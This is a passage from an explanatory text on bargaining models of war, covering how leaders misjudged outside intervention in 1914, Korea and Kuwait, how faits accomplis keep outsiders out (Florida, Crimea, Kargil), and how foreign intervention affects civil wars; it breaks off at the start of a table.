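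Suppose the challenger thinks there is a 10% chance that the target has a secret ally certain to help, and that 30% of targets without an ally would refuse its demand out of determination alone. If the target refuses, the challenger should raise its estimate of r from 0.1 to about 0.27. A target with the ally puts r at 1, so the two estimates still differ by more than two thirds, and there is still no settlement both would accept.

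### Germany and Britain in 1914

German leaders hoped in July 1914 that Britain would stay out of a continental war. Their ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, had often warned them that it would not. In February the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had urged him to be more optimistic, reasoning that Germany's fleet would make the British think carefully before protecting France. Mombauer (2016), in *Sir Edward Grey, Germany, and the Origins of the First World War*, describes other warnings that should have reduced German hopes. On 9 July Grey, the British foreign secretary, told Lichnowsky that Britain would in no case be on the aggressor's side. This ruled out helping Germany but did not commit Britain to fight for France.

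When Russia warned German leaders that it would not tolerate military action against Serbia, they suspected a bluff, because Russia would have given the same warning whether or not it meant to fight. Jagow had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

The German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, also avoided asking directly what Britain would do. Fearon explains that asking would have revealed how strongly Germany supported Austria's plans and made Germany look like the aggressor. Bethmann instead pretended to go along with Grey's mediation proposals. As a result, Grey may not have understood until 29 July, the day after Austria declared war on Serbia, that a stronger warning was necessary.

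Even a direct question might not have produced a useful answer, because the British government had not decided. History News Network's *Hard Truths about Britain's Entry into World War I* describes a Cabinet in which a majority undoubtedly favoured neutrality. Grey later recalled that the Cabinet could not give anyone a pledge until Germany was about to violate Belgium's neutrality. A German leader could therefore reasonably think in mid-July that Britain might stay out. The larger mistake was to combine that hope with a war plan that required invading Belgium, the step most likely to unite the British in favour of fighting.

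Several of Grey's contemporaries thought an early warning would have prevented the war. Eyre Crowe, a senior Foreign Office official, wrote on 25 July that Germany might hesitate if it realised Britain would fight beside France and Russia, though he had changed his mind by 31 July. David Lloyd George, a Cabinet member who later became prime minister, criticised Grey in his memoirs for not warning Germany early.

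Mombauer argues that Germany would have gone ahead anyway. Its military leaders thought they could win a war that would probably include Britain, and they feared that Russia would later be too strong to resist. In the bargaining model, they expected Britain's entry to have little effect on their chance of winning, so they had little reason to care about r. Their fear of Russia was a commitment problem, which better information about Britain would not have solved. Levy also concluded that war was already likely when the crisis began, given the alliance structure and the leaders' interests and domestic problems.

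This argument is more convincing for the generals than for Bethmann. After Grey's stronger warning reached Berlin, Bethmann spent the night of 29 July urging Austria to accept mediation, which suggests the prospect of British intervention did matter to him. Russia's general mobilisation soon ended that effort. A firm warning in early July might have led him to offer Austria less support, but a Cabinet that leaned towards neutrality could not have given one. A correct belief about Britain would probably have made war less likely, but there is no strong reason to think it would have prevented the war.

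Russia's decision also fits poorly with the idea that leaders fight because they expect an easy victory. Debs argues that Russian officials lacked confidence in their chances but preferred war because they were highly resolved. When Russia mobilised, its French allies and German enemies both celebrated. Each thought the other side's decision to fight justified its own plans.

### The invasion of South Korea in June 1950

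North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, could not invade the South without Soviet weapons and Stalin's consent. According to a Soviet record of their talks in April 1950, Stalin said that information from the United States suggested a mood against interfering, which the first Soviet atomic bomb and Moscow's alliance with the new communist government in Beijing had strengthened. Kim replied that the Americans would not risk a major war, and that he would win too quickly for them to intervene anyway.

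They had good evidence for this. The United States had withdrawn its combat troops from Korea in 1949, and its military chiefs thought the country had little strategic value. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, described an American defensive perimeter in the Pacific that included Japan and the Philippines but not South Korea. He added that countries outside it could appeal to the United Nations if attacked. Historians disagree about how much the speech influenced Stalin, who had more important reasons for confidence.

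North Korea invaded on 25 June. President Truman ordered air and naval support for the South within two days and committed ground troops on 30 June. The attack itself made South Korea seem more important to American leaders, because they feared that accepting the invasion would encourage further aggression elsewhere. Fearon notes that scholars sometimes explain the intervention as an effort to protect a reputation for being willing to fight. American leaders had not been hiding a plan to defend South Korea, so even a perfectly informed spy in Washington might have reported in May that the Americans would stay out.

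A correct belief would more likely have prevented the attack in this case than in the other three. Stalin's concern about American troops in 1949 and his later insistence on a quick war suggest that he wanted to avoid fighting the United States. He also refused to commit Soviet troops and told Kim to rely on China for help.

An opposing interpretation is that Stalin accepted or even wanted American intervention because it would draw American forces away from Europe. He described this advantage in an August 1950 letter to the Czechoslovak president, Klement Gottwald. But by then the United States was already fighting and Stalin had to defend his policy to an ally, so his questions before the invasion are better evidence of what he wanted.

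If the decision had been Kim's alone, a correct belief about American intervention would have been less likely to stop him. Both he and the South Korean president, Syngman Rhee, wanted the whole peninsula, so there was little prospect of a compromise that either would have accepted for long. Better information would have kept the peace by making the invasion unattractive, but it would not have resolved the dispute.

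### China's entry in the autumn of 1950

After the landing at Inchon in September, American and South Korean forces drove the North Korean army out of the South. The United States then decided to advance beyond the 38th parallel, the old dividing line, and unite Korea under a non-communist government. At this point the United States was the challenger, North Korea the target and China the outside power.

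On 3 October 1950 the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, that China would intervene if American troops crossed the 38th parallel. American officials discounted the warning. They thought Panikkar too sympathetic to Beijing, and suspected that China was trying to influence a coming vote on Korea at the United Nations. They also thought China had missed its best opportunity to intervene, in the summer, when the Americans held only a corner of the peninsula. On 12 October the CIA judged that full-scale Chinese intervention was possible but not probable that year. Three days later General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the UN forces, told President Truman there was very little chance of it.

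The warning was also less certain than it appears in hindsight. Around the time Zhou spoke to Panikkar, Mao told Stalin that many Chinese leaders favored caution about sending troops. Over the next few days Mao decided to intervene, but he hesitated again when he learned that Soviet aircraft would not immediately protect his army. As Yoder and Cohen argue, he also wanted to convince Stalin that China was a reliable ally, a motive that American analysts could not easily observe.

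Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu River in force on 19 October, moving at night and hiding during the day. They attacked South Korean and American units in late October, then broke off contact in early November. MacArthur took the withdrawal as a sign of weakness and launched what he expected to be a final offensive on 24 November. About 300,000 Chinese troops were in Korea by then, several times the American intelligence estimate. They drove the UN forces back below the 38th parallel.

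Better information might have prevented the war with China, though not the Korean War itself, which had already started. Truman's orders of late September allowed operations in the North only if China and the Soviet Union had neither entered nor threatened to enter. This suggests that the Americans would not have advanced if they had believed a warning. Once the advance was under way, new orders allowed MacArthur to keep fighting Chinese forces if he had a reasonable chance of success. By then the Americans were underestimating both how likely China was to fight and how well it would fight. Correcting only their estimate of r might not have been enough, because they thought they could defeat a Chinese army.

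If the Americans had stopped at the 38th parallel, Mao seems more likely to have stayed out of the war than to have intervened. His hesitation in October suggests that he would have welcomed a reason to stay out, and Zhou had indicated that an advance by South Korean troops alone would not bring China in. But some historians think Mao wanted to expel the Americans from Korea altogether, in which case he might have intervened anyway.

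### Iraq and Kuwait in 1990

In July 1990 Iraq accused Kuwait of producing too much oil and of stealing from a shared oilfield, and moved troops to the border. On 24 July the State Department said publicly that the United States had no defence treaty with Kuwait. The next day the American ambassador, April Glaspie, met Saddam Hussein. According to the Iraqi transcript, she told him that the United States had no opinion on disputes between Arab states, such as Iraq's border disagreement with Kuwait. According to her report to Washington, she also warned him that the United States could not excuse settling disputes by anything other than peaceful means.

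These statements gave Saddam some reason to expect that the Americans would stay out. He also doubted that they could tolerate a costly war, and told Glaspie that American society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, later denied that Iraq had taken her words as permission, and said on the American television programme *Frontline* that Iraqi leaders already considered the United States hostile. If he was right, the meeting mattered less than many accounts suggest, though Aziz, as the foreign minister of a defeated government, had an obvious motive to deny having been misled.

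Kuwait thought that Iraq was probably bluffing and did not ask for American troops, so it did not behave like a target emboldened by the promise of rescue. The most important disagreement may therefore have been about whether Iraq would attack, which the disputants could have misjudged even if they had agreed on r.

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. President Bush told reporters that morning that he was not discussing intervention, but he sent troops to Saudi Arabia within a week. By January 1991 the United States had about half a million troops in the region, and the United Nations had authorised force if Iraq did not withdraw by 15 January. Saddam let the deadline pass, and the American-led coalition drove his army out.

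Saddam Hussein's refusal to leave Kuwait is the best evidence that he might have invaded even if he had expected intervention. By January he could hardly have thought intervention unlikely, yet he still chose to fight. But giving up a conquest in public would have hurt him more than abandoning a secret plan in July. He may also have believed that the coalition would settle for a compromise after suffering heavy losses. A clear American threat in July, supported by troops in the Gulf, would probably have made a full invasion less likely, though it might not have prevented a smaller attack. Arab governments were then advising Washington not to provoke him.

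### Attackers that guess right

Most attackers do not face a great power. In *War expansion and war outcome*, Gartner and Siverson (1996) studied wars between 1816 and 1975 and found that the states that started them won most often when the war stayed one against one and least often when other states joined the target. They concluded that attackers behave like predators, picking states they know they can defeat if no one comes to help. This makes small wars more common than large ones.

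On this view, the four cases are exceptions in which the attacker misjudged the bystanders. But help for the target would lower an attacker's chance of winning even if the attacker had expected it, so the difference in outcomes does not by itself show what attackers believed.

An unexpected intervention also does not prove that a leader made a mistake. In the running example, a challenger that correctly estimates r at 0.25 still gains by fighting. If 100 such challengers fought, outside powers would join about 25 of the wars. A historian who studied only those 25 would find leaders who had expected to fight one opponent and ended up fighting two, although each had judged the odds correctly. To show that a leader misjudged r, historians need evidence that the estimate was unreasonable when the leader made it, such as the ambassador's reports that the German government ignored.

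The four cases also cannot show how often misjudgement causes war, because they were chosen from disputes that ended in war. Suppose that challengers underestimate r in 80% of all disputes, including those that end peacefully. If underestimating r had no effect on whether war happened, it would still precede 80% of wars. This selection also leaves out challengers that expected intervention and did nothing, so it hides successful deterrence.

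Iraq's other confrontations with Kuwait offer a limited comparison with its 1990 invasion. In 1961 Iraq claimed Kuwait, Britain sent troops and no invasion followed. In October 1994 Iraq again moved forces towards the border, the United States quickly reinforced the area and Iraq withdrew them. Outside troops arrived before any attack in both crises, unlike in 1990. But Iraq may not have intended to invade in 1961, and by 1994 war and sanctions had badly weakened its army.

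## Quick seizures and limited aims that keep outsiders out

Iraq seized the whole of Kuwait in 1990 and ended up at war with an American-led coalition. A challenger that fears intervention can instead take a small piece of territory quickly and stop. This is a fait accompli, a limited gain made by force or stealth before others can respond, which leaves them to accept it or escalate. A challenger can also moderate its demands in negotiations, but in a fait accompli it acts without making a demand, and the outside power has to decide whether to reverse the seizure.

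### A slice too small to fight over

Suppose the target holds the whole prize and the outside power values it at 1. If the challenger seizes a slice, the outside power can raise the target's chance of recovering it by 0.3, but would lose 0.12 by fighting. It therefore joins only if the slice is larger than 0.4, since 0.3 times 0.4 is 0.12. If the challenger seizes 0.39, the outside power stays out because joining would gain it only 0.117, slightly less than the 0.12 it would lose.

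Speed raises this limit. If the challenger has dug in by the time help arrives, and help adds only 0.15 to the chance of recovery, the outside power will tolerate any seizure up to 0.8 of the prize. If help adds only 0.1, it will not fight even for the whole prize. Kofman (2020) argues in *Getting the Fait Accompli Problem Right in U.S. Strategy* that the Baltic and Taiwan scenarios that worry American planners are mostly conquests of whole states, and so not true faits accomplis. An attacker there would have to rely on speed alone. Seizing one of Taiwan's small outlying islands would fit the definition better.

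After taking 0.39, the challenger can take another 0.39 and then the remaining 0.22. An outside power that judges each seizure separately never fights, although it would have fought over a single seizure of everything. This is usually called salami tactics, from the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who said he had sliced away his rivals' parties like salami. It works only if the earlier slices cannot be won back. If a war over the second slice could also win back the first, the outside power would be fighting for 0.78 and would join.

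*Salami Tactics* (Maass 2021) models a rival that also worries about later seizures. The rival accepts a seizure if its losses from retaliating would exceed the chance of reversing it multiplied by everything at stake, including the later losses it expects. With the numbers above, the largest seizure the outside power will tolerate is 0.4 minus the further loss it expects. If it sees a 50% chance of a second seizure of 0.39, it will fight over anything larger than about 0.2. If it is sure that the challenger will eventually take everything, it will fight over the first seizure, however small.

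Foresight on both sides would limit the challenger without stopping it completely. Suppose the challenger seizes territory only when it expects no intervention, and each side knows how the other will reason:

1. If the target has 0.4 or less left, the outside power will not fight for it, so the challenger can take the rest.
2. A target with slightly more than 0.4 is therefore safe. Any further seizure would lead to the loss of all it has left, and the outside power would fight to prevent that.
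3. If the target has between 0.4 and 0.8, the challenger can cut it down to slightly more than 0.4, because the total loss is too small to fight over.
4. A target with slightly more than 0.8 is safe, because the next seizure would eventually cost it more than 0.4.

A challenger that starts with nothing can therefore take just under 0.2 and must then stop. This is much better for the target than losing everything, but it requires the outside power to be confident about several future moves. In practice, the outside power may not know whether the first seizure will be the last, and the challenger has a strong incentive to say that it will be.

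### Why a challenger might seize before negotiating

A seizure uses up resources even if nobody resists, so both disputants should be able to find a settlement they prefer to it. In *A Strategic Logic of the Military Fait Accompli* (2016), Ahmer Tarar examines why seizures still happen by adding seizure to the usual choice between bargaining and war.

In the running example, the challenger holds 0.5 of the prize and expects 0.6 from war. Suppose it can also seize enough to raise its share to 0.75, losing the equivalent of 0.02 in the process. The target would accept the seizure because it would keep 0.25, more than the 0.2 it expects from war. The challenger would end up with a net 0.73. Both would do better with a negotiated settlement that gave the challenger 0.74.

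If the challenger opens negotiations, however, the target can use the time to fortify its border. Once a quick seizure is no longer possible, the challenger's alternative to a settlement is an ordinary war, and the target has to concede only 0.6. The target would like to promise not to fortify, but it would gain by breaking that promise as soon as talks began. An article in War on the Rocks describes Tarar's explanation as this kind of commitment problem, in which the challenger does not trust its opponent to hold off on preparations that would make a seizure harder.

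A lack of information can also lead to a seizure. In Tarar's model, as Maass describes it, a state that receives an ultimatum can respond with a fait accompli instead of accepting the ultimatum or going to war. For example, if a target underestimates how dissatisfied the challenger is, it may offer too little, and the challenger may then take more without starting a full war.

War follows if the challenger misjudges how much the others will tolerate. If it is as unsure of the target's war cost as in Fearon's model, raising its share to 0.75 by force carries the same 25% risk of war as demanding 0.75 would. The challenger can also misjudge the outside power. If intervention would cost that power 0.09 instead of 0.12, it will fight over any seizure larger than 0.3, and a challenger that seizes 0.39 will have to fight two opponents. The challenger may then be unable to withdraw without public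 humiliation, whereas it could have quietly dropped a private demand.

### What the record of seizures shows

In *By Fait Accompli, Not Coercion* (2017), the political scientist Dan Altman compared territorial seizures with territorial threats. Between 1918 and 2016, he found 112 land grabs, in which a state's forces took territory from another state and meant to keep it. He found only 13 cases in which a publicly declared threat led the other state to hand over territory.

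Even if half of the land grabs had later failed, they would still outnumber the successful threats by more than four to one. But the comparison understates how much the prospect of force matters in negotiations. The 13 successful threats don't include cases where a government gave up territory after a private warning, or because it could see what would happen if it refused. The bargaining model predicts many such concessions.

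Altman's later study, *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020), finds that challengers before 1945 often started a war and then tried to occupy large territories. Since then, they have more often seized a small region and then tried to avoid a war. Attempts to conquer entire states have become much rarer, but small seizures have not. The U.S. Army War College's *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* reports 65 limited seizures since 1945.

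Challengers have increasingly targeted places with few inhabitants and no garrison. Altman's doctoral thesis, *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (2015), argues that they also exploit grey areas in a defender's red lines, the limits it has warned them not to cross.

These choices are consistent with challengers wanting to keep outsiders out, but equally consistent with wanting to avoid a war with the target. An empty island gives its owner little reason to fight and an ally little reason to intervene. Separating the two motives would require comparing similar territories whose owners did and did not have a protector. Past seizures may also be a poor guide to future ones, because many of today's most dangerous disputes pit China or Russia against American allies. In *The Future of Conquest*, Altman (2021) expects the United States to find these disputes harder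 to stay out of.

Small seizures can still lead to large wars. Argentina took the Falkland Islands in 1982, when they had fewer than 2,000 inhabitants, and Britain sent a fleet to retake them. Miscalculated faits accomplis started many of the wars since 1945, according to a Dickey Center (2026) summary of Altman's book *Taking Territory*, which covers 175 attempted conquests between 1918 and 2024.

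In existing data sets, only one of ten threats to reverse a seizure succeeded. Threats made beforehand would not necessarily have failed as often, because these ten were aimed at an unusually confident group. A challenger that has already gone ahead with a seizure has usually convinced itself that its opponents will not fight.

Some seizures may be small for reasons unrelated to retaliation. Altman and Lee (2022), in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, argue that the value of the land or the ethnicity of its people does little to explain why disputes escalate. In their account, those who seize territory often want to be seen doing it, and officers trying to advance their careers are often behind the attempt. *Land Grabs are Domestic Politics by Other Means*, a dissertation, finds that states are more likely to grab land when they face unrest at home. A small piece of territory may be enough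 for an officer or government that mainly wants a visible success.

### Florida and Crimea

Maass tests his model on two expansions, the American acquisition of Florida from Spain and Russia's seizures in Georgia and Ukraine. In the model, a state is most likely to seize a small piece of territory when retaliation would do great damage, the gain would be hard to reverse, the seizure takes few resources, the rival does not fear much further loss, and the state expects further gains. The last two conditions conflict, because the more a state hopes to take later, the more reason its rival has to resist now. A state with large aims therefore needs to make them look limited.

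American presidents took Florida from Spain in stages while keeping other powers out. James Madison sent agents to encourage local rebellions, then annexed the area around Baton Rouge in 1810 and Mobile in 1813. He disowned one of his agents when Britain protested. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson captured most of the remaining Spanish forts, and President James Monroe rebuked him firmly enough to convince the Spanish negotiator that Jackson had acted without orders. Spain hoped for help from the European powers, but at a conference that October the British foreign secretary secured an agreement to refuse it military aid. Spain agreed to cede Florida in 1819.

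Britain stayed out because it wanted trade concessions from Spain and had no interest in restoring the Spanish empire. The small size of each seizure had little to do with its decision. Washington was well informed about Britain's position, so the Florida case is better evidence that challengers act when they know outsiders will stay out than that carefully limited seizures keep outsiders out.

Russia began seizing Crimea in late February 2014, days after protests drove out Ukraine's pro-Russian president, Viktor Yanukovych. Soldiers without insignia took over the regional parliament, airports and military bases, and set up checkpoints between Crimea and the rest of Ukraine. President Vladimir Putin described them as local self-defence groups. Russia annexed the peninsula less than three weeks after the soldiers took the parliament. Ukraine lost about 10,000 square miles, two million citizens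 and most of its navy. The U.S. Army War College counted only one Ukrainian casualty.

There is some evidence that Putin worried about an American military response. He said in a 2015 documentary that he had been ready to put Russia's nuclear forces on alert. The disguises and the talk of protecting Russian speakers also gave Western politicians who favoured restraint arguments for it. But American intervention was unlikely from the start. Ukraine was not an ally, and President Obama quickly ruled out a war. The speed of the operation probably had more to do with Russia's need to isolate Ukraine's army before the new government in Kyiv could organise a defence.

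Fear of outsiders is even less able to explain the size of the seizure. Crimea was heavily populated and had many Ukrainian troops, unlike the targets that challengers now tend to choose. Russia already had a naval base at Sevastopol, soldiers nearby and many sympathisers in the population. Putin said that without annexation NATO's navy might have ended up there, and his approval rating rose by about 20 points afterwards. These facts explain why he wanted Crimea in particular. If his priority had been to limit retaliation, he could have left Crimea nominally independent, as Russia had done with South Ossetia and Abkhazia after its 2008 war with Georgia.

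Maass thinks Putin probably expected sanctions and went ahead anyway. In his model, a challenger can do this when the gain is large and punishment is unlikely to reverse it. Suppose the challenger values a slice at 0.39, loses 0.02 by seizing it, and would lose another 0.1 to sanctions, which have a 5% chance of forcing it out. The seizure still has an expected value of about 0.25.

The Western response did become stronger with repetition. In 2008 the United States did little more than fly a Georgian brigade home from Iraq and send humanitarian aid, whereas in 2014 it and the European Union imposed sanctions in stages. The model predicts this if the second seizure made a third seem more likely, but the response may also have been stronger because annexation was a more blatant breach of international law. Maass chose his two cases because they matched his model closely, so they illustrate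 how step-by-step seizure works but cannot show how often it succeeds.

### Kargil

In the winter of 1998–99, Pakistani soldiers secretly crossed the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir between India and Pakistan, and occupied mountain posts near Kargil that Indian troops left empty in cold weather. The posts overlooked the road that supplied Indian forces further north. Pakistan said the men were Kashmiri militants. India discovered them in May 1999 and attacked with infantry, artillery and aircraft, while keeping its forces on its own side of the line. More than 500 Indian soldiers died in the fighting. On 4 July Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, met President Clinton in Washington and agreed to withdraw.

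The planners do not seem to have been trying to keep outsiders out, even though the land looks like a good choice for a fait accompli because it was remote, uninhabited and temporarily undefended. Both countries had tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and Pakistani generals apparently expected foreign governments to fear nuclear war enough to call for an immediate ceasefire. That would have left Pakistan holding the posts and drawn international attention to Kashmir. Outsiders did get involved, but the United States told Pakistan to leave, and even China, its closest partner, offered no real support.

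Fear of India better explains the small size of the operation, because a larger attack would have risked a general war. Even this caution had limits, since by several accounts the plan grew from about a dozen posts to more than a hundred. The operation also depended on secrecy instead of speed, with soldiers moving in over several months.

A small group of generals planned the operation, and how much they told Sharif is still in dispute. Many Pakistani officers also wanted to avenge India's seizure of the nearby Siachen Glacier in 1984, a fait accompli that Pakistan had never managed to reverse. This fits Altman and Lee's emphasis on ambitions within the military, though the generals may also have believed the posts were worth having.

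The operation failed mainly because the planners misjudged India. The posts threatened India's supply road, so they mattered much more than their area suggested. Sharif and India's prime minister had signed a declaration on reducing tensions in February, so the discovery of the posts made Pakistan's other promises look worthless and further seizures look more likely. Because the posts were hard to resupply, India had a good chance of retaking them. American pressure made it easier for Sharif to withdraw, but Indian troops had already recaptured important positions by the time he flew to Washington.

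### Possible answers and their weaknesses

The most direct answer is to put forces in the places a challenger might seize. In the first example, suppose the outside power would lose 0.05 by doing nothing after its own soldiers were attacked. It would then fight over any garrisoned slice larger than about 0.23, rather than only those larger than 0.4. Whether such tripwires deter attacks is disputed, but Altman says in slides for NSI (2018) that they are often the best tool against faits accomplis in particular. He also lists objections. Sending troops can provoke the challenger, soldiers from smaller allies may not be enough, and deploying American soldiers may not be worth the risk. There are also too many empty islands and border posts to garrison them all, and a challenger can move on to the next undefended one.

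An outside power could instead arrange to respond automatically, for example by giving local commanders standing orders to fire on intruders or by passing a law that imposes sanctions after any seizure. This removes the decision that the challenger is trying to exploit. But an automatic response needs a precise trigger, and the challenger can then see exactly how far it can go. Disguised soldiers can also leave it unclear whether anyone has crossed the line. And the outside power will be tempted to cancel the response. If the challenger seized a slice of 0.05, the outside power would lose 0.12 by intervening and save an average of 0.015. If it could not cancel the response, the seizure of a border post or a lost patrol's accidental crossing might start a major war.

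Maass prefers making the seizure harder, by fortifying important points and improving early warning, and preparing punishments that are less burdensome to carry out, such as sanctions, cyber operations or seizing something the challenger values elsewhere. Threats scaled to small losses are easier to believe. If sanctions reduced the outside power's payoff by only 0.02 and had a 10% chance of reversing the seizure, it would be willing to use them over any slice larger than 0.2.

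The drawback is that the challenger may accept the sanctions and keep what it seized. If those sanctions reduce its payoff by 0.1, a seizure of 0.25 would still leave it about 0.1 better off. Russia's prime minister estimated that sanctions had cost his country more than $100 billion by the end of 2015, but Russia kept Crimea. Fortifying in advance avoids this problem but requires the outside power to spend money on places it may not care much about, and challengers tend to choose such places because the outside power cares less about them.

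## Outside intervention in civil wars

After taking Crimea in 2014, Russia armed separatists in eastern Ukraine. Few rebels have a treaty promising such help, so they and the government they oppose have to guess who might intervene. Their guesses can affect whether a civil war starts, how long it lasts and who wins. Each effect needs its own evidence, because an outside power may deter some rebellions but prolong the wars that still start.

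### Hopes of rescue in Bosnia and Kosovo

Most groups with serious grievances never take up arms, but a few rebel even though the government is likely to massacre them in response. Kuperman (2008), in *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention*, argues that such groups in Bosnia and Kosovo rebelled because their leaders expected foreigners to rescue them.

Kuperman interviewed at least a dozen leaders from each group and considered other strategic reasons for rebelling. The leaders might not have believed the threats of retaliation, might have expected a massacre whatever they did, or might have thought they could win alone. Very few of them gave any of these reasons.

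In February and March 1992, Bosnia's Muslim leaders twice accepted a European plan to divide the republic into ethnic cantons before it left Yugoslavia, then withdrew their acceptance within days each time. The plan gave Muslims 44% of the territory, equal to their share of the population. The leaders then declared independence, months before their forces were ready, because they feared Western governments would withdraw an offer to recognise the new state. The war killed about 100,000 people, and the 1995 settlement divided the country much as the rejected plan would have.

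The Muslim officials, except for two who had left the ruling party, told Kuperman they had believed recognition would bring protection. Most had expected to lose several thousand people before help arrived. Omer Behmen, a senior party figure, said their forces needed only to hold out until foreign governments intervened.

Kosovo's Albanians suffered far more discrimination than Bosnia's Muslims but remained peaceful for most of the 1990s. In late 1997 a rebel group, the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), began shooting Serbian police. Hashim Thaci, one of its founders, later said the rebels knew that any attack would bring ruthless retaliation against civilians. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in March 1999. Yugoslav and Serb forces expelled about 850,000 Albanians and killed about 10,000 before their government gave in after 11 weeks.

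Testimony given years later can be self-serving, but these leaders admitted that they had knowingly put their own people in danger. A 1993 press report also described Kosovo Albanian plans to fight from the mountains until Western forces attacked. This is good evidence that hopes of rescue encouraged the rebels, but weaker evidence that those hopes caused the wars.

One objection is the neutrality argument that Cetinyan applied to ethnic minorities. If the government in Belgrade had seen the same threats of intervention as the rebels, it should have offered better terms. Kuperman suggests several reasons why it might not have, including different estimates of r and a fear of encouraging other groups to rebel. In Kosovo, Belgrade did respond to the threat at first by limiting its use of force in early 1998 and agreeing to withdraw troops that October, but the KLA used the ceasefire to retake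 territory.

Critics also doubt that "moral hazard" is the right name for the problem. The term usually describes risks the insurer cannot see, but the KLA's attacks were public, so NATO could have made its help conditional on the rebels' restraint. In Bosnia, American officials urged President Alija Izetbegovic to abandon the canton plan, hoping recognition would deter the Serbs. Western governments could have avoided both mistakes without giving up humanitarian intervention.

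Expected rescue also does not explain the timing of the Kosovo rebellion very well. The United States threatened to intervene in Kosovo as early as December 1992, but the rebellion began only after weapons became available from Albania in 1997. Kuperman replies that the weapons allowed the KLA to carry out an existing plan. This is plausible, but it would mean that the supply of arms mattered as much as the hope of rescue. Most of the Bosnian leaders said they would still have seceded without the hope of rescue, but only after acquiring more arms and foreign support.

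### Signals of support before a war

Both of Kuperman's cases ended in war, so they leave out groups that expected help but stayed peaceful. Researchers have struggled to study such groups because most data sets record intervention only after fighting has begun.

*External Intervention, Identity, and Civil War* (Sambanis, Skaperdas and Wohlforth, 2017) uses the Cold War as a rough measure of expected help, since rebels could then hope that one superpower would oppose a government backed by the other. Earlier studies had found more civil war in ethnically polarised countries, which have a few large groups instead of many small ones. The paper finds this relationship only during the Cold War. The result fits the idea that foreign rivalry turns ethnic divisions into wars, but many other things changed when the Cold War ended.

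Their second test covers 296 smaller conflicts, of which 94 grew into civil wars. Escalation was more likely when foreign troops supported the rebels and less likely when they supported the government, though the second result was less consistent. Both results became stronger when the researchers compared conflicts within the same country, which removes the effect of permanent differences between countries. But outsiders may send troops when they see that a conflict is about to grow, and the troops' own fighting adds to the deaths that turn a small conflict into a civil war.

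A foreign sponsor can also make a settlement impossible even when both sides agree on r. In the model by Sambanis and colleagues, the sponsor may promise economic aid that a region receives only if it wins autonomy. Suppose rebels would win with probability 0.4 and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The rebels would accept 0.3 of the prize, and the government would concede up to 0.5. If victory would also bring the rebels aid worth 0.6, they expect 0.54 from war, which is more than the government would concede, so no settlement satisfies both sides.

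Expected support for a government can deter rebellion. David Cunningham found in 2016 that countries with strong military and political ties to the United States were less likely to face violent challenges, apparently because potential rebels expected the Americans to help the government. Sambanis and colleagues find this evidence convincing but point out that a protected government may use its security to repress minorities, so the absence of civil war does not necessarily mean that the government has made concessions.

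The kind of signal may also matter. In Thyne's study of cheap and costly signals, hostile words from abroad towards a government were associated with a higher risk of civil war, whereas costly signals made no clear difference. Rebels may read a foreign leader's criticism as an offer of help while the government dismisses it as talk. Supportive words are similarly dangerous if the government believes them and the rebels do not. An outside power that wants to prevent a war therefore has reason to make its intentions clear to both sides.

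### Colombia and the risk of war with Venezuela

The risk of foreign involvement can also restrain a government that is winning. Galindo-Silva (2020), in *Conflict externalization and the quest for peace*, models a government and a rebel group that each decide whether to attack. A neighbouring state may join the rebels, but only if the government attacks. If the neighbour joins, the government cannot defeat the rebels.

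Suppose the rebels attack a strong government. If the government hits back and the neighbour stays out, it wins with probability 0.9. If it doesn't hit back, it wins with probability 0.7. When the chance of intervention is 30%, hitting back lowers its overall chance of winning to 0.63, so it does better by holding back. Attacking such a government raises the rebels' chance of winning by only 0.2. If the losses they expect from war outweigh that gain, they will not attack either.

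A weaker government might win with probability 0.5 if it hits back and only 0.2 if it holds back. It would hold back only if the chance of intervention were above 60%, compared with 22% for the strong government. Strength therefore makes a government more willing to hold back, but it also makes a cautious neighbour less willing to intervene. In Galindo-Silva's model, the threat of intervention guarantees peace only if the neighbour is motivated enough by non-material aims such as ideology.

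The model was built with Colombia in mind. In the 2000s, Colombia's army roughly halved the number of fighters in the FARC, the country's largest rebel group, and many of the remaining fighters moved to the borders with Venezuela and Ecuador. Colombian forces raided a FARC camp inside Ecuador in March 2008, and both neighbours sent troops to the border. Gabriel Silva, a defence minister under President Álvaro Uribe, later said he had offered to capture FARC leaders in Venezuela but Uribe had refused because it was too risky. Uribe's successor, Juan Manuel Santos, announced peace talks in September 2012, and the government and the FARC signed an agreement in 2016.

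Silva's account is direct evidence that fear of war with Venezuela stopped one attack. It is less clear what role that fear played in the peace talks. Santos restored relations with Venezuela within days of taking office in 2010, so the risk of war had probably fallen well before the talks. He also kept attacking the FARC inside Colombia, and his forces killed its top leader in 2011. The rebels' losses and Santos's preference for a settlement may be enough to explain the agreement.

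The result also depends on the neighbour joining the war only if the government attacked. Galindo-Silva finds that if the neighbour might also join after a rebel attack, war always remains a possible outcome. As with a conditional commitment, the outside power must be able to tell who attacked and must withhold help from a partner that started the fighting.

### How long civil wars last

Once a war has begun, outside intervention tends to prolong it, according to Patrick Regan's 2002 study of 150 conflicts from 1944 to 1999. Interventions on one side were associated with shorter wars than neutral interventions were. Help for both sides is a particular problem because it can preserve the balance between them, which gives each a reason to hold out for victory or better terms.

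Balch-Lindsay, Enterline and Joyce found in 2008 that opposing interventions also make it harder to negotiate a settlement, because several foreign governments have to accept it. Cunningham argued in 2010 that outside states pursuing their own aims create a similar problem. Even if a government and rebels agreed to share power, for example, a neighbour that had joined the war to seize a border area could block the deal. Noel Anderson added in 2019 that when rival powers support both sides, each side bears less of the burden of fighting and has more difficulty judging the other's determination.

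In *The Dynamics of Competitive Intervention*, Han and Keskin (2025) count pairs of foreign states on opposite sides of a civil war, so two supporters of the government and three of the rebels make six pairs. Their data cover 1975 to 2017 and include any confirmed support, from weapons and money to intelligence.

They report their results as effects on the hazard, the rate at which ongoing wars end. A hazard ratio of 0.90 means this rate is 10% lower. The table shows their published estimates converted to hazard ratios.

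| | Hazard ratio | Hazard ratio after controlling for the number of intervening states |
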